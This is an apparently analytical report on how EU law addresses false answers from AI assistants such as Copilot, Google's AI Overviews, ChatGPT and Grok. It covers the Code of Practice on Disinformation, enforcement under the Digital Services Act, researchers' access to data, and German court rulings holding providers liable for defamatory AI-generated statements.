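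Under Commitment 20, signatories promise tools for assessing the "accuracy" of digital content, but its two measures deal only with origin and authenticity. Google has not accepted the commitment for any service, but it describes its watermark, SynthID, at length in a report under the Code on all three of its services. The watermark now covers text, images, audio and video, including output from Google's Gemini models, and Google has applied it to more than 10 billion items. Because Google has not accepted the commitment, the audit of its Code commitments does not have to test how well the watermark works.

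Commitment 22 is about helping users judge sources. Under Measure 22.1, a service would offer ratings from independent organisations, and under Measure 22.2 it would use such signals in its ranking or let users opt in to this. These ratings can keep a propaganda site out of an answer, but they are less useful against an outdated page on a reputable site. For example, if Copilot copies last year's election deadline from a respected newspaper, a voter gets the wrong date even though the newspaper deserves its good rating.

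Measure 22.7 calls for features that lead users to authoritative sources, such as information panels, which suit questions about voting procedure. Google and Microsoft both accept the measure, but the figures they report under it concern crises. Google reports about 150 million views of its crisis alerts, and Microsoft reports the number of changes to search results about the war in Ukraine.

### Fact-checks of claims that nobody has published

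The fact-checking commitments work best when a false claim is already circulating. Under Measure 21.1, a company that uses fact-checks should report how often people saw them compared with the original false content. This ratio makes sense for a post with a view counter, but less sense for an assistant's answer, which may exist in thousands of wordings that no fact-checker has seen.

Two of the measures also apply only to signatories that "showcase User Generated Content". Measure 31.1 requires them to use fact-checkers' work consistently, and Measure 32.2 requires them to show fact-checkers what effect that work has. An assistant's ordinary answers are not user-generated content, though a published custom GPT might contain some. If OpenAI joined the Code, it could reasonably leave out both measures for most of ChatGPT.

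Fact-checkers usually choose claims that have spread widely. They would rarely see a false deadline that a model generates in private conversations, and they could not check every wrong date in advance. Their work is more useful against propaganda that an assistant retrieves and repeats. Measure 31.3 provides for a shared repository of fact-checks, which platforms would help to fund, and an assistant could search it before answering questions about disputed claims. But Full Fact's tests suggest that publishing a fact-check does not guarantee that a model will use it.

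Bing has not accepted the fact-checking commitments, but it takes in fact-checks through ClaimReview, an open format that lets search engines recognise them, and uses signals from fact-checkers in its ranking. A company that leaves out a commitment may therefore still act in that area, but it can stop without amending its subscription.

### What Microsoft reports about Bing

The March 2026 reports cover July to December 2025 and are the first since the Code became part of the DSA's system. The next reports, on the first half of 2026, also cover a period before ChatGPT's designation.

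Microsoft describes several generative features in its report on Bing under the European Union's Code. AI summaries can appear above ordinary search results, Copilot Search builds a whole page of generated results, and two other tools create images and videos. Microsoft does not subscribe to Commitment 15 for any of these features. It is hard to argue that the commitment is irrelevant, at least to the image and video tools, because they can produce the kind of content it gives as its example. Microsoft's best argument is probably that Bing does not disseminate the content, since users cannot post it there.

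Microsoft uses this argument under Measure 18.2, where it writes that there is "generally no risk of viral spread" of generated content through Bing. The claim is reasonable for falsehoods that users pass on to one another. A user who creates a fake picture of a ballot box has to post it on another service to reach an audience, and Microsoft describes filters and terms of use meant to prevent such misuse. But the argument does not cover wrong answers that Copilot Search gives to many people separately.

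Microsoft provides few figures for checking its claims. Four indicators apply to the measures it accepted under Commitments 16 to 22, and it answers three with "N/A". It says it has no relevant data on violations of its policies against false information, because Bing has no news feed and users cannot post there. It also says it is hard to tell which changes to search results came from information shared by other companies.

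The remaining indicator concerns "defensive search interventions", in which Bing promotes authoritative pages and demotes weaker ones for certain queries. Microsoft reports how many queries about the war in Ukraine it treated this way and how many impressions those queries produced. It also applies the interventions to Copilot Search. The figures measure how often Bing intervened, not whether a summary or a Copilot answer was correct before or after.

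The totals in the table are also wrong.

| | Interventions | Impressions |
|---|---|---|
| EU total as printed | 30,277 | 784,614 |
| Sum of the 27 Member States | 41,142 | 772,925 |
| Total for the European Economic Area as printed | 43,511 | 784,614 |

The printed totals for the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, match the country figures. For impressions, Microsoft seems to have copied the EEA total into the EU row. The printed number of EU interventions is more than a quarter too low, with no obvious explanation in the country rows. These are small errors in a minor table, but adding up a column would have revealed them.

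A more serious question is why the number of interventions varies so much between countries. Microsoft reports 8,298 in Germany and 4,747 in France, but none in nine Member States, including Bulgaria, Hungary and Latvia, and between one and three in five others, including Estonia, Lithuania and Romania. Yet Microsoft writes that it takes these actions globally and automatically translates the queries into other languages. People in the Baltic states presumably search for news about the war too. The zeros may come from how Microsoft collects the data, or the interventions may rarely work in smaller languages. Microsoft should explain which, since Copilot Search relies on the same ranking.

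Most of the new measures that Microsoft lists under Commitment 22 have little to do with Bing's answers. They include AI training for journalists, teaching material based on the game Minecraft, and a newsroom toolkit downloaded 1,857 times in three months. These projects may help people judge what they read, but they would not help a voter who sees a confident answer with a wrong date and has no reason to doubt it.

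### What Google reports about Search

Google subscribes to Commitment 15 for Search and YouTube. Its answer for Search under Measure 15.1 describes a policy against manipulated audio, video and images that show events that never happened, but does not mention generated text. Google says it repeated the answer from its previous report because it had nothing new to share. However, it had extended AI Overviews to almost every Member State during 2025.

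The same note appears above 11 of Google's 23 written answers about its commitments for Search. Repeating these answers leaves the main change to Search almost unmentioned, although repetition is sensible when a policy has not changed. Google names AI Overviews and AI Mode only under media literacy, where it says it has added them to a course on evaluating information. In the second half of 2025, one session of that course in Europe trained 16 librarians, educators and similar professionals.

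Google gives more detail for YouTube. Creators must disclose realistic altered or synthetic content, and YouTube then labels it. Users in the EU saw these labels about 5.3 billion times in six months. People can also ask YouTube to remove AI-generated content that imitates their face or voice. These rules suit a video-sharing service because each uploaded video is stored and can carry a label. The Gemini app has no separate section because Google did not sign the Code for it.

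Google also reports that it took action 30,609 times worldwide in Search against material such as false or misleading facts and claims that contradict medical consensus. The features it lists include news, images, video and "webanswers", but not AI Overviews. Google considers it impossible to report how many people saw manipulative content before it acted, because it cannot know in advance what users will search for. That is a fair objection to a before-and-after count, but it would not prevent Google from sampling and checking a few thousand AI Overviews.

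One of Google's indicators is informative about languages. It shows how often Search displays a notice when the results for a query do not seem very relevant. The notice appeared for 0.233% of queries in Latvia and 0.085% in Ireland. Estonia and Slovenia were also well above the EU average of 0.125%. Italy had a high rate too, but the pattern suggests that people in some small countries more often search for things on which little useful material exists. An assistant that answers from the same web would have less material to draw on there and more reason to warn its users. Google writes that it is exploring new ways of giving such notices through its AI features, but it does not report how often AI Overviews carry one.

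Google's main tool for judging sources, "About This Result", now includes AI-generated text. It normally describes a website with an extract from Wikipedia, but if Wikipedia has no article about the site, Search may show an AI summary with links to its sources. Obscure sites are the most likely to lack an article, and they give the model the least reliable material to summarise. Google does not report how accurate these summaries are.

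Google also reports notifications received through the Code's Rapid Response System. During the elections in Ireland and Moldova, YouTube received 173 and removed content or accounts in response to 63. Google Search received none in either election, so, as with Bing, the figures reveal little about its generated answers.

### How complete the reports are

The most thorough published scores for the signatories' reports predate most assistants. Mündges, Park and other academics examined the first reports under the strengthened Code, 859 pages in total, which Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published in early 2023. Two reviewers independently scored each answer, measure by measure, as 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good), and recorded whether it lacked information that the Code required. The lead authors settled disagreements between the reviewers.

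| Signatory | Measures with missing written information | Measures with missing figures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Apart from Twitter, the companies scored about the same, and a difference of 0.1 on a three-point scale is weak evidence of which did better. The gaps in their reports are more informative than the scores. Companies often described a policy when they were supposed to report how they had carried it out under the Code. Asked about tools that teach critical thinking, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. Meta wrote of its fact-checking labels that "we know this program is working" but gave little evidence.

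The scores measure how well companies answered the questions, so a company could score 3 for fully describing a measure that had no effect. Each company's score is also an average over the measures it had accepted, which means it can raise its average by dropping the measures it reports on badly. This is a reason to read any later scores together with the subscriptions.

Mündges and Park did not assess the 2026 reports, so their scores are no substitute for a new review. But some of the faults they found persist. Google's answer on AI systems describes a policy but gives no results, and Microsoft gives no figures for most of its Bing indicators. A reviewer using the same method today could mark an answer as complete even if it left out generated text, because the Code's questions do not cover it.

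### What a revision would have to change

Reviewers of the 2018 Code complained that it was vague and had no measurable indicators, so the 2022 version added detailed measures and indicators. The Task-force must regularly discuss whether new technology or legislation calls for further changes, and it can make them.

A short revision could adapt the Code to AI assistants. Commitment 15 could apply to any signatory whose AI system answers users' questions, whether or not the answers reach the public. The definition of misinformation could expressly include errors that a model makes by itself, so that no provider could dismiss them as "reporting errors". The fact-checking measures could refer to generated answers as well as user-generated content.

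The most useful change would be for signatories to report a new indicator, the share of answers about elections and health that contain a serious error, measured separately for each official language from a random sample of real questions. Readers could then compare Copilot Search's error rates in Estonian and German. The Task-force would have to agree on a common method, since companies could otherwise choose easy questions or define "serious" differently. It would also need to protect users' privacy, perhaps by having the provider remove personal details before independent reviewers see the answers.

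The Task-force decides by consensus, so Google and Microsoft could each block an indicator that might embarrass them, and OpenAI would gain the same power by joining. Alternatively, where a significant systemic risk concerns several very large services, Article 45 of the DSA allows the Commission to invite their providers to draw up a code with specific measures and a reporting framework. The Commission could propose a separate code for assistants, as the EU has for marking AI-generated content, though providers could still decline to sign it.

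The Commission can also ask for better information under the existing Code. Commitment 42, which Microsoft accepts for Bing, obliges signatories to provide "proportionate and appropriate" data on request during elections and crises, including special reports. Before the next national election in a Member State, the Commission could ask Microsoft how often Copilot Search gives the wrong voter registration deadline in that country's language.

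## How regulators supervise assistants

Companies can decline a request for figures under the Code, but the DSA lets the Commission compel a designated service to answer. National coordinators have similar powers over smaller assistants, though the DSA places far fewer duties on those assistants. No regulator appears to have fined a provider under the DSA for an assistant's false answers.

### From a question to a fine

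An investigation often starts with a request for information under Article 67, which the Commission can make by simple request or by formal decision. A company can be fined for a misleading answer to either, but it can be penalized for not answering only if the Commission has adopted a decision.

The Commission can then open formal proceedings if it suspects a breach. Opening them proves nothing against the provider, but it takes the matter out of national hands. In March 2026 the Commission took over a Dutch investigation of Snapchat in this way, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026) records. (The Bundesnetzagentur is Germany's network regulator and its Digital Services Coordinator.)

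| Step | What the Commission does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 67) | Asks for documents, data or explanations | Bing, over generative AI, 2024 |
| Formal proceedings (Article 66) | Announces which suspected breaches it is investigating | X, over Grok, January 2026 |
| Interim measures (Article 70) | Orders urgent steps before the case is decided | Threatened against TikTok over a rewards programme, 2024 |
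| Preliminary findings (Article 79) | Sets out its objections, to which the provider may reply | Meta, over scam advertisements, December 2026 |
| Commitments (Article 71) | Makes the provider's promises binding and ends that part of the case | TikTok, over its advertising archive, December 2025 |
| Decision and fine (Articles 73 and 74) | Finds a breach and may impose a fine | X, €120 million, December 2025 |

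Few cases go through every step. A company's commitments can end a case without a fine, and a fine may be followed by years of litigation and supervision. X, for example, had to present a plan to correct its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. The Commission approved the plan in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

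If ChatGPT gave voters the wrong registration deadline two weeks before registration closed, interim measures would be the only formal step quick enough to help. To order them, the Commission would need open proceedings, a risk of serious damage to users and initial evidence of a breach. The wrong date alone would not be a breach, so the Commission would have to show that OpenAI had probably failed to assess or reduce the risk. This would be hard to do in two weeks, and contacting the company informally would probably help voters more.

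The slower steps can still change how providers assess their risks. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announces preliminary findings that Meta did not properly assess how severe and how likely the risk from scam advertisements was. According to the Commission, Meta also overlooked specific tactics, such as AI-generated videos and images of public figures, and the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports. Meta can still reply, and the Commission may change its mind. The Commission could raise much the same objection about an assistant if, for example, OpenAI rated its election risk "low" without addressing the published tests of ChatGPT.

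### Assistants below the threshold

A national coordinator can demand information, inspect premises, order a provider to end a breach and impose fines. If Le Chat counts as a search engine, France's coordinator could use these powers to check whether Mistral provides a contact point and clear terms of use for it. The coordinator could not make Mistral measure how often Le Chat misstates election rules, because that duty applies only to designated services.

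The power to request user numbers may be more useful. Under Article 24(3), the coordinator or the Commission can ask a search engine's provider at any time for its current figure and an explanation of how it was calculated. An assistant can grow a great deal between two half-yearly publications, as ChatGPT search did when its EU users nearly tripled in one such period.

Users can complain to the coordinator in their own country under Article 53, but the complaint must allege a breach of the DSA. A German voter misled by a small assistant would struggle to identify such a breach. The German coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, received 2,033 complaints about possible breaches in 2025, according to its *Activity report 2025* (2026). It sent 255 complaints to other Member States, including 237 to Ireland, where many large providers have their European headquarters.

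The German authority issued no orders and imposed no fines under the DSA that year. It had 34 posts for the work, about half the number estimated for specialist tasks alone in the draft German implementing law. By late May 2026 it had opened 42 procedures and closed 14, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Status Quo DSC* (2026). Providers had usually fixed the problem once the authority wrote to them, so it got results even without fines. But the procedures mostly concerned channels for reporting illegal content, reasons for restrictions and complaint handling, and an assistant can meet the requirements in all these areas and still give wrong dates.

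### The 2024 requests and the follow-up to Bing

The Commission first used the DSA to ask about hallucinations on 14 March 2024, less than three months before the European Parliament elections. It sent requests to Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X, according to Irish Legal News' *EU asks online platforms how they’re minimising AI risks*. It also named viral deepfakes and attempts to influence elections as risks. The questions covered both the creation and the spread of generated content, according to FIPA's *Europe asks Google, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms*. Out-Law News reported that the companies had until 5 April to answer the questions about elections and until 26 April to answer the rest.

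Microsoft's answer left out internal documents and data that the Commission wanted on two features, Copilot in Bing and an image generator. On 17 May the Commission therefore adopted a binding decision under Article 67(3). It based the decision on a suspicion, linked to elections and civic discourse, that Bing had breached its duties to assess and mitigate risks. According to the European Commission, Microsoft had until 27 May, ten days before voting began, to supply the missing material or face a fine of up to 1% of its turnover.

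This remains the clearest case in which the Commission treated an assistant's invented answers as a possible breach of the DSA. The Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings afterwards. The documents may have satisfied it, or it may have had more urgent cases. The DSA requires the Commission to publish its decisions on fines, commitments and interim measures, but not the answers it receives to requests for information. An inquiry can therefore end without the public learning why, or how often the assistant was wrong.

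### Grok and the limits of the January 2026 case

The European Commission sent questions to eight services in March 2024, including X. In May it sent X further questions about its moderation staff and generative AI, with answers due by 17 May (European Commission, 2024). The formal case over Grok came much later and had little to do with false statements.

Around the turn of 2026, people on X used Grok to undress and sexualise real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 such images of children. On 26 January the Commission opened proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X assessed and reduced three kinds of risk from Grok:

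- the spread of illegal content, including manipulated sexual images;
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence;
- serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

This list omits elections and civic discourse, although Article 34 lists them separately. If Grok gave voters on X the wrong registration deadline, the error would fall outside the case as announced. The Commission could extend its investigation, as it did on the same day with a December 2023 case on X's recommender systems. The older case now also covers X's move to a recommender based on Grok, and the Commission is examining "all systemic risks" connected with those systems, according to IT-Online. Those risks could include the promotion of false posts about an election, but the older case concerns the posts Grok selects for people's feeds rather than the text it writes.

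The Grok case could still affect how regulators handle false answers. The Commission is investigating whether X should have sent it a separate risk assessment before introducing Grok's functions. A decision on that point would help clarify when a new AI feature has a "critical impact", whatever harm the feature later causes.

The other part is what the yearly assessment must cover. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk. From the legal and technical links between X and Grok's three variants, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", so X should have included it either way. If the Commission agrees and explains what makes a system "related", its reasoning could also help to settle whether OpenAI must assess the answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. OpenAI could still argue that its case is different, because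 X deployed Grok inside a social network where its replies appear in public.

The case was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. The Irish coordinator is taking part, and the Bundesnetzagentur has collected information from German organisations for the Commission.

### Complaints about AI Overviews

The complaints about Google's AI Overviews began with publishers who feared losing readers. In September 2025 an alliance of German media groups, associations and non-governmental organisations complained to the Bundesnetzagentur that the feature breached the DSA (Brooker, 2025, *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*). According to heise online's *AI summaries*, the alliance wanted the Commission to open proceedings against Google because only the Commission can enforce the duties on systemic risk.

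Italy's newspaper publishers' federation, FIEG, made a similar complaint in October 2025 to AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator and Digital Services Coordinator. According to AGCOM's resulting decision, *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026), FIEG argued that AI Overviews reduce the diversity of sources, threaten publishers' income and select sources by opaque criteria. FIEG also argued that they increase the risk of disinformation, because an answer may be invented or taken out of context and users cannot easily check it.

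AGCOM sent Google questions about its terms, its use of data, how it produces and ranks answers, its relations with publishers and its checks on accuracy. Google replied in January 2026 that AGCOM had no power to demand this information, but answered anyway "in a spirit of loyal cooperation". Google's objection was reasonable, because AGCOM had relied on a provision about what a coordinator may include in a referral to the Commission, and that provision does not clearly allow it to question a company based in Ireland.

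Google mainly argued that AI Overviews and AI Mode are functions of Google Search, not separate services. It said they use Search's existing ranking systems and help people discover pages they would otherwise have missed. This argument may help Google against the claim that it is replacing search with something else, but it also makes it hard for Google to deny that the duties on Google Search cover the text of the summaries. Google also said that both people and automated systems check the answers for accuracy, but the published decision contains no error rate.

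AGCOM was not fully convinced, noting that users never choose AI Overviews or accept specific terms for them, because the summaries appear in a search engine they already know. On 29 April 2026 it asked the Commission to assess the matter under Articles 27, 34 and 35. Articles 34 and 35 clearly apply to Google Search, but the reference to Article 27, on recommender systems, is weaker because its wording covers only platforms.

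A coordinator can refer a very large service to the Commission under Article 65(2) if it has reason to suspect that the service has breached its extra duties. The German authority had already sent a similar request, according to AGCOM. The Commission therefore has two national referrals, as well as the risk assessment that Google submitted before the launch. Article 65 sets no deadline for dealing with referrals, and the Commission does not appear to have opened DSA proceedings over AI Overviews.

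If it does, false answers may be only a secondary issue. AGCOM's main concern was media pluralism, and the data it received from the publishers showed that summaries make people less likely to visit the original sites. That data doesn't show whether the summaries are accurate. A case about a wrong registration deadline would need different evidence, most of which Google holds.

### What researchers may ask for

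Article 40 gives researchers two ways to obtain data from designated services. Article 40(12) requires providers to let them use data already public on the service's interface, such as posts and view counts. Article 40(4) lets researchers seek internal data once a coordinator has vetted them. Under both provisions, the research must concern systemic risks and the researchers must be independent of commercial interests.

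A researcher in Berlin who wants internal data from Google can apply to the Bundesnetzagentur, which makes an initial assessment and passes the application to the Irish coordinator. The coordinator decides whether the researcher and the project meet the conditions, including data security and a commitment to publish the results free of charge. If they do, it sends Google a reasoned request. Google then has 15 days to ask for a change, for instance because disclosure would endanger trade secrets, and any such request must propose another way to provide the data.

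The rule on public data works best for social networks. It can also help with Grok's replies on X, which anyone can read, and perhaps with published custom GPTs. The fine against X is therefore somewhat relevant to assistants, because one of the breaches was poor access to public data. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations are private, so they provide no public data to collect.

Researchers can ask an assistant their own questions, as in the tests described earlier, but they learn little from one answer. If an assistant gives a wrong deadline in 5% of conversations, a tester who asks once will probably get the right date. The tester would need 59 separate conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, and that covers only one question in one language.

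Answers also differ between users. Google told AGCOM that whether an AI Overview appears depends on factors such as the user's location, age and account type, and that answers can vary with time, context and personalisation. Researchers can automate the work. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), for example, used a web crawler to study when summaries appear and how faithful their claims are. But a crawler has no search history and no real need for the answer, so its results may differ from what a voter sees.

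When AlgorithmWatch searched for information about the German government in September 2025, several of Google's AI Overviews still named Olaf Scholz as Chancellor, four months after Friedrich Merz had taken office. By late October, it found far fewer summaries on political subjects. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, AlgorithmWatch says it could not tell whether Google had changed the feature in response to the German complaint or for some other reason. Nor could it find out how many people had seen the error. An archive of generated summaries would have helped with both questions, but none exists.

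### AlgorithmWatch's request and the wait for data

In October 2025, in the first week the procedure was available, AlgorithmWatch applied for Google's data on how many people still visit websites after a search. The data would show the effect of AI Overviews on publishers, but not how often the summaries are false.

There is no sign that AlgorithmWatch has received the data. By late May 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur had received nine applications from four research institutions. It had forwarded three to Ireland, where one failed and two were still pending in June. The applicants had withdrawn the other six because they could get what they needed under the rule on public data. The authority does not name the applicants, so AlgorithmWatch's request could be in any of these groups. About seven months after the procedure began, none of the nine applications had led to access to internal data.

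AlgorithmWatch requested data on chatbots in February 2024, ahead of the European Parliament elections. The procedure for obtaining such data became usable only 20 months later, when the new Parliament had been sitting for more than a year.

Researchers will be able to apply for data on ChatGPT once OpenAI's extra duties begin. The most useful request would be for a random sample of election questions and answers, with a note of whether ChatGPT had searched the web for each answer. This would raise serious privacy problems, since people tell an assistant things they would not post on a social network. OpenAI could remove names and let researchers work on its own secure system, but someone would still have to check that the remaining text did not identify anyone. Judging by the German experience, a team that applied in January 2027 would probably not get the data before the French presidential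 election in April.

Regulators can get data more easily than researchers because they need no vetting. Under Article 40(1) and (3), the Commission and the coordinator in the provider's home state can demand data and an explanation of how the provider designed and tested its algorithms. The Commission could ask OpenAI for error rates by language in the first week of January and publish a summary, provided that it protected trade secrets. Independent researchers would still need to check whether OpenAI had chosen easy questions.

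### Consumer and media law

Some regulators have turned to older laws that apply regardless of whether an assistant is an intermediary or how many users it has. In June 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM, which is separate from AGCOM, began investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek. The authority suspected an unfair commercial practice because DeepSeek had not warned users clearly enough that its assistant could hallucinate. It closed the case around the turn of the year after DeepSeek committed to clearer and more prominent warnings.

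The case took about half as long as the Commission has needed for some preliminary findings under the DSA, and it involved an assistant that no one had designated. It was also much easier, because the authority only had to check what DeepSeek told users about the product, which anyone can see on screen. It did not have to measure how often the product was wrong, and DeepSeek could comply without correcting any answers.

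German media regulators have gone further by treating generated answers as the company's own content. On 14 July 2026 ZAK, a joint commission of the 14 state media authorities, announced that Google's AI Overviews and the assistant Perplexity were subject to German media law (Reuters, *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*). These were its first rulings against AI services. The regulators argued that the DSA's liability exemption does not cover the answers because they are independently created content (The Decoder, *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*).

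ZAK accused Google of pushing links to journalism into the background with its summaries. Like AGCOM, it was concerned mainly with the visibility of other people's work. But the classification could have wider effects, because a regulator that treats a company as the author of an answer has less reason to look for a user who supplied a false claim in it. Google Search is still a search engine under the DSA, so both sets of rules can apply to the same summary.

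The drawback is that requirements and enforcement could differ between Member States. An assistant might have to show one kind of warning in Italy and display sources differently in Germany, while a voter in a smaller Member State would depend on whether a local authority has the staff and the interest to act. Providers would have good reason to prefer a single European decision, if it came in time.

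### Too slow, or a threat to speech

Critics in Europe mostly complain that the Commission acts too late. AlgorithmWatch's *Happy Birthday, Digital Services Act!* describes "delays and gaps in enforcement", but credits the DSA with TikTok's withdrawal of the rewards programme. Vergnolle regards Grok as the test, because if the Commission cannot secure consequences over sexual images of children, where the illegality is clearest, it is unlikely to do better with disinformation.

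The dates support the complaint, since the Commission took two years to fine X and more than two and a half to reach preliminary findings on Meta's scam advertisements. Delay is a particular problem with assistants because companies replace their models often. If an investigation of ChatGPT's election answers took two years, the Commission would be judging a model that hardly anyone still used. Some of the delay is justified because providers have a right to see the evidence and reply, and a hasty decision may fail in court. These reasons apply much less to a request for error rates, which involves no accusation and could be completed in weeks.

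The US government objects to enforcement of the DSA, and American officials have called the law online censorship. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X's challenge to the €120 million fine at the EU's General Court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, accused the Commission of trying to control American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens, and that the Commission enforces them objectively and with plenty of evidence.

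The jurisdictional argument is weak for X's social network, because the DSA covers services offered to people in the EU wherever the provider is based. It may be stronger on which companies behind a service count as its "provider", a word the Commission read broadly in that decision. The court's answer could matter for Grok, which xAI developed and X offers on its platform.

The existing cases also give little support to the charge of censorship. The Commission fined X for a misleading verification badge, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers. The Grok case concerns sexual images, many of them illegal. The Commission has not announced in either case that it wants X to remove lawful opinions, and nothing in the published part of the Bing inquiry suggests it wanted that from Microsoft.

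A case about false answers would come closer to what the critics fear. Officials would have to decide which answers mislead people, and a provider worried about a fine of 6% of its turnover might make its assistant avoid contested subjects. This risk is small for questions about a registration deadline, because an electoral authority can confirm the one right answer, but much greater for questions about whether immigration raises crime. The Commission could reduce the risk by starting with errors that are as easy to confirm as a wrong deadline and by asking providers to count refusals as well as mistakes.

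Both groups of critics also suspect that the Commission chooses which cases to pursue on political grounds. It is enforcing the DSA while negotiating tariffs with the United States, and Vergnolle warns of intense American pressure to scale back enforcement. Regnier said that "nothing will change because of a DSA case" in the trade talks. Johannes Heidelberger, who heads the German coordinator, wrote in the Bundesnetzagentur report that the law must stay out of EU-US political bargaining. Outsiders have no good way to check whether it does stay out. If the Commission had to answer referrals such as AGCOM's by a fixed deadline and publish its reasons, outsiders could at least see when it had decided not to pursue a case.

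## Whether the provider answers for what its model says

A fine under the DSA does not help a person whom an assistant has falsely called a criminal. That person has to go to a civil court or a data protection authority and show that the company behind the assistant is responsible for the text. The DSA's liability exemption gives a defence to companies that store other people's information. German courts have mostly held companies responsible for what their AI systems write. But a claimant also needs a law that gives them a right to sue, and usually nobody has that right when an assistant gives a wrong registration deadline.

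### The exemption and the neutral role

Article 6 of the DSA exempts a hosting service from liability for information a user provides, as long as the service does not know that the information is illegal or removes it quickly once it finds out. Suppose a Facebook user falsely posts that a candidate for mayor has a conviction for fraud. Meta owes the candidate no damages for the time before it learned of the post, and it keeps its exemption if it then removes the post quickly. Articles 4 and 5 similarly exempt mere conduit and caching services, again only for users' information. Courts can still order any of these services to end an infringement.

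The exemption is only a defence. If a provider cannot use it, the claimant still needs a legal ground such as defamation, as they would against any other company.

The EU Court of Justice developed a further test under the older e-commerce law. In *Google France* (2010), trade mark owners objected to advertisements that appeared when people searched for their brands. The Court asked whether Google's role was neutral, meaning technical, automatic and passive, without knowledge or control of the stored data. Taking money from advertisers did not by itself make Google's role active, but its part in drafting the advertisements was relevant. *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) applied the test to marketplaces, which take an active role if they help promote or present sellers' offers.

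An assistant's provider seems to fail this test, because its model drafts the entire answer. The provider could reply that the drafting is automatic and that no employee knows what the answer contains. This reply has some support in a 2021 judgment on YouTube, in which the Court held that automated indexing and recommendations do not by themselves give a platform knowledge of specific illegal videos. But users had uploaded those videos, and the exemption covers only information that users provide. An invented conviction does not meet that condition, even if the model produced it automatically.

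### What German courts have decided

In the first German case about Grok, LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court (Landgericht, or LG) prohibited xAI from repeating a statement about Campact, a campaigning association, under threat of a fine of up to €250,000. On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X had posted a reply listing organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any state money. xAI presented no evidence for the claim, so the court treated it as untrue. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on the account. The use of AI did not change this, because Grok described its statements as based on facts, which would lead users to trust them more. The court did not discuss the DSA's exemption in its short order.

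A Munich regional court discussed this question in LG München I (2026). When someone typed a publishing house's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and advised readers on what to do. The system had apparently confused the publisher with other companies, and an article it cited did not mention the publisher. The publisher complained to Google on 2 February 2026, but a search eight days later still produced similar text.

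On 28 May the court ruled that the overview was Google's own statement. The text had its own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google therefore could not rely on Article 6. Google argued that readers could check the links, but the court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without reading the article inside. The court granted eight of the publishing house's ten requests. By then Google was showing a different text, but the court saw a risk that the old claims would return. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

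The regional court in Aachen prohibited Google from spreading claims that its AI Mode had generated about a former chief physician, according to Schebitz (2026) in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*. According to the output, the physician had harassed a secretary on a business trip, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and left with a six-figure settlement. The physician had never faced even a criminal complaint. The system had apparently attached another former employee's story to the physician's name, which did not appear in the linked newspaper articles.

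A company can be held responsible for what its chatbot says even if another firm built it. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a cosmetic clinic whose website chatbot had falsely told a visitor that the two doctors in charge were specialists in plastic surgery. The clinic blamed a technical error and said that an outside firm had trained the chatbot only on correct information. The higher regional court in Hamm treated the answers as the clinic's own commercial conduct under unfair competition law. After the complaint, the clinic had stopped the false answers with an instruction to the model and a keyword filter, and the court took this as proof that the clinic had enough control. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

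Google won a trade mark case in Berlin four days after the Munich decision (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company had objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The court found that Google had not used the trade marks itself. It reasoned that the summaries are a new format for search results, that users do not expect Google to create content of its own, and that Google does not steer what the summaries contain.

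SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) considers the Munich and Berlin rulings potentially compatible because they address different legal questions and different facts. Trade mark infringement requires a company to use the mark in its own commercial communication, and a company can make a statement without advertising anything. The perfume summaries in the Berlin case largely matched the search results, while the Munich overview contained claims that its sources did not make.

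Their reasoning still conflicts on two points. The Berlin court thought Google had no decisive influence on the content, whereas the Munich court stressed that only Google could influence the algorithms. The Munich view is more convincing, since Google chooses the model, its instructions and how it ranks sources. The second point, whom users regard as the author, is harder to settle because the BBC's research suggests that many readers partly blame the news source for errors in an AI summary.

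Four of the five cases were also urgent proceedings about whether a company had to stop. German law does not require fault for such an order, but it generally does for damages. To win damages, the physician in Aachen would have to show that Google had been careless, which is much harder than showing that the text was false.

### Prompts, retrieved pages and rankings

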